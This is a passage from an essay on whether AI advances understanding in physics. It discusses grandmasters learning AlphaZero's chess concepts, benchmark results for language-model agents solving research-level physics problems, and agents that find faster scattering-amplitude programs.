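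Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results don't show which player got which score.

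| Player | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Puzzles seen in all three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 36 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 | 36 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 | 36 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 | 48 |

All four improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. If the puzzles were equally hard and independent, that gain would be about 2.3 times the expected random variation. The fourth player solved one more puzzle than before. Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and they had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

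The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster could explain that the detour helped by leaving a weakness near the black king, which in one line justified White's giving up the queen. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and solved two of four new ones after it.

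Another concept involved giving up material for space on the board. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected the right move in a later one because it seemed to let Black keep the extra material. In other cases, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that familiar strategies still guided the players' choices.

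This is inspiration in Krenn's sense, since AlphaZero supplied the examples and the players had to find the idea. It worked partly because chess puzzles have definite answers, which AlphaZero can provide, and because grandmasters have spent years learning from such puzzles. Newsroom America reports that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied if they could not fully explain their methods to colleagues.

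Physicists could try something similar with a network that sorts jets, by looking at pairs of jets, guessing which one the network would classify as a top quark, and then checking the network's output. But a jet can contain dozens of particles, and no one has trained since childhood to judge jets at a glance. A physicist who became good at guessing would still need to turn that skill, and perhaps a hunch, into a quantity that others could calculate.

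### Machines that calculate from the theory

Language models avoid part of this problem because they can work with the concepts and equations that physicists already use. Researchers now run them as agents that can search the literature, write and run programs, and correct their own work over many steps. The models have improved quickly. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models could solve few of its research-level problems.

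By October 2026, the best agent could solve nearly every problem in a harder collection. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gathered 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to scattering amplitudes. Each would typically take a leading expert about a day without AI. In one problem, the agent has to calculate how often an axion, a hypothetical light particle, turns into a photon by scattering off the electrons in a solid. A program then compares the agent's numbers with the expert's.

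The table shows how many of the 50 problems each agent solved in a single run, with and without access to the web.

| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra, which cost about $2.30 per problem, at first seemed to have solved nearly 90 per cent of the problems, according to Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. When the researchers gave it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the experts had made the mistakes. The experts checked and agreed. A readable derivation allows this kind of check. When ShellFlow and the recorded data disagree about the Z peak, nobody can go through the network's reasoning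 line by line to find the error.

The one problem that no agent solved was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, the reverse of most of the other problems. This is close to what symbolic regression does, and to what physicists do when they look for a law behind their data. But a single problem is weak evidence of a general limitation, especially since the solution depended partly on a play on words in the question.

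These were also what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique leads to a new result. They graded only the final answer, so an agent could in principle reach it by faulty reasoning, although the answers were too specific to guess. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also graded the intermediate steps. The five models they tested reproduced between 49 and 68 per cent of a set of published results. When the researchers changed the theoretical assumptions, so the models had to work out new consequences, the range was 19 to 74 per cent. Tools helped most of the models, but conceptual errors and gaps in the arguments remained.

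Low scores can also come from faulty tests. Sous (2026) reports in *Is Physics Dead?* that GPT-6 Astra scored at most 32 per cent on CritPt, another set of research-level problems. When Sous and colleagues had physicists re-grade the answers on leading benchmarks, they found that the best models were close to full marks and that errors in the evaluations had hidden this.

Agents can also carry out the calculations that lead from a theory to predictions about collisions. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) describes ColliderAgent, which starts from the Lagrangian of a proposed theory. It generates the diagrams, calculates the amplitudes and cross sections, simulates the detector, and works out which versions of the theory the data exclude. Unlike ShellFlow, it uses the Lagrangian as a physicist would, with the same programs.

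### Faster programs for amplitudes

Researchers have also shown that language models can propose algorithms that make amplitude calculations more efficient, as Wehlen (2026) reports in *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations*.

The most famous example of such an improvement is human work. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found that certain amplitudes for any number of gluons, which had seemed to need enormous sums, collapse into one line. If gluons i and j spin the opposite way from all the others, then for gluons in a fixed order

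|A|² ∝ (pᵢ·pⱼ)⁴ / [(p₁·p₂)(p₂·p₃) … (pₙ·p₁)]

where the dots are the products of four-momenta that many surrogates also take as input. The short formula gives the same numbers as the long sum, but it is far quicker to calculate and shows something the sum concealed. The amplitude becomes very large when two neighbouring gluons are nearly parallel, because one of the factors in the denominator is then close to zero.

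Gu and Krippendorf (2026), in *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs*, use coding agents to search for improvements of this kind. An agent receives a correct but slow program for an amplitude and rewrites it. A separate test program rejects the new version if its results differ from a trusted calculation by more than about one part in a million. The versions that pass get a score for speed or simplicity, and the next round starts from the best.

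In one search, this produced a program that was on average 805 times as fast as the original for a special class of gluon amplitudes. Another search, which covered 20 processes, cut the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of 48 and the running time by a factor of about six. For six gluons, the resulting program was 277 times as fast as the corresponding part of the event generator Sherpa, but 14 times slower than specialised code from MadGraph. Gu and Krippendorf have not yet tested it inside a complete generator, where other steps also take time.

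The agents mostly combined methods physicists had invented. Experts also chose the processes, the trusted results and the definition of a good program. But the search gives physicists a readable program that still calculates from the theory, while a surrogate replaces the amplitude with an opaque approximation. In related work, Cheung, Dersy and Schwartz trained a transformer to simplify long amplitude formulas. The network is opaque, but anyone can check that the short formula equals the long one.

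### When a derivation is readable but no one grasps it

The objection to prediction without theory therefore applies to networks like ShellFlow, which learn the statistics of collisions directly, but not to AI in general. A language model is at least as opaque as ShellFlow and has far more parameters, but physicists don't have to trust it if it supplies a derivation they can check. In Duede's terms, the opacity affects only the discovery of the result, not its justification.

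A derivation can still be too long for anyone to take in. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, mentions a 1,147-page proof by OpenAI's AI about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind the strong and weak forces. The proof settles one half of a famous open problem, whether such a theory exists in a strict mathematical sense. It passed review, but physicists had long taken its result for granted. Checking each step shows that the result is right, but it doesn't let anyone see roughly why, or predict what would change if an assumption did. De Regt and Dieks expect an intelligible theory to make this possible.

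Physics already has long calculations that no one reads term by term. Computers carried out the one for the Higgs cross section, but the physicists who wrote the programs had chosen the method and knew what each part was for. When an AI produces a long proof, someone has to recover that overview afterwards. A language model could help by explaining its own proof at several levels of detail, and a good explanation would bring it close to Krenn's agent of understanding. Physicists could check such an explanation against the proof, but they have nothing similar for checking an explanation of ShellFlow.

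Theorists disagree about how much of their work will remain human. Chandra and colleagues, who include the physicist Suvrat Raju, point out that before physicists can do a calculation with a definite answer, they have to build a theory, ask a good question about it, and turn that question into something that can be calculated. In their experience, AI agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems and are poor at switching to a simpler and equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. They can't quantify this impression, but suggest it may explain why agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

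Sous, too, thinks the hardest part of physics is choosing which calculation to do. In 1983, Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, an odd pattern in how electrons carry current in a strong magnetic field. No computer could have handled so many interacting electrons. Laughlin guessed the form of the solution from its symmetry and its behaviour in limiting cases, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

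Physics World reports that Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, disagreed with Schwartz in a talk and called asking questions "100% our domain", at least so far. Ginsberg argued that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while the best physicists give a different one.

At least one physics paper counts against Ginsberg's claim that models are incapable of an unexpected answer. *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, describes a paper on changes to quantum mechanics that a physics journal accepted after peer review. Its main idea came from GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Hsu compares working with such models to having a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague". One paper doesn't show that models can regularly choose good questions.

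Other theorists mainly use the models to calculate more. The quantum gravity theorist Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that AI helps a growing number of physicists with work they might once have thought too long to attempt. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty answers in TheoPhysEval, now has GPT-6 Astra check one of his old papers for mistakes each day, and he nearly always gets comments back. Kagan-Kans suggests that physicists might calculate less as a result and spend more time on concepts.

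That would help understanding only if people can learn the concepts without doing the calculations. Many physicists developed their intuition by working through problems much like those in TheoPhysEval, and Chandra and colleagues write that such problems are no longer suitable as first research projects, except purely as practice. 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for now. Physicists could still set the problems as exercises, just as chess players still study positions that a computer solves instantly. The players who studied AlphaZero's ideas could follow them because they had already spent years playing chess.

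A computer can check a proof, but only experimental data can show that its assumptions describe nature. In quantum gravity, observing the relevant effects would require a machine far beyond current technology. One researcher has used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new proposal in this field, according to the Chinese article that mentions the Yang–Mills proof, but no experiment or computer can currently check whether it is true. Physicists could study the equations of such a theory and reason with them without knowing whether they had understood anything about the world.
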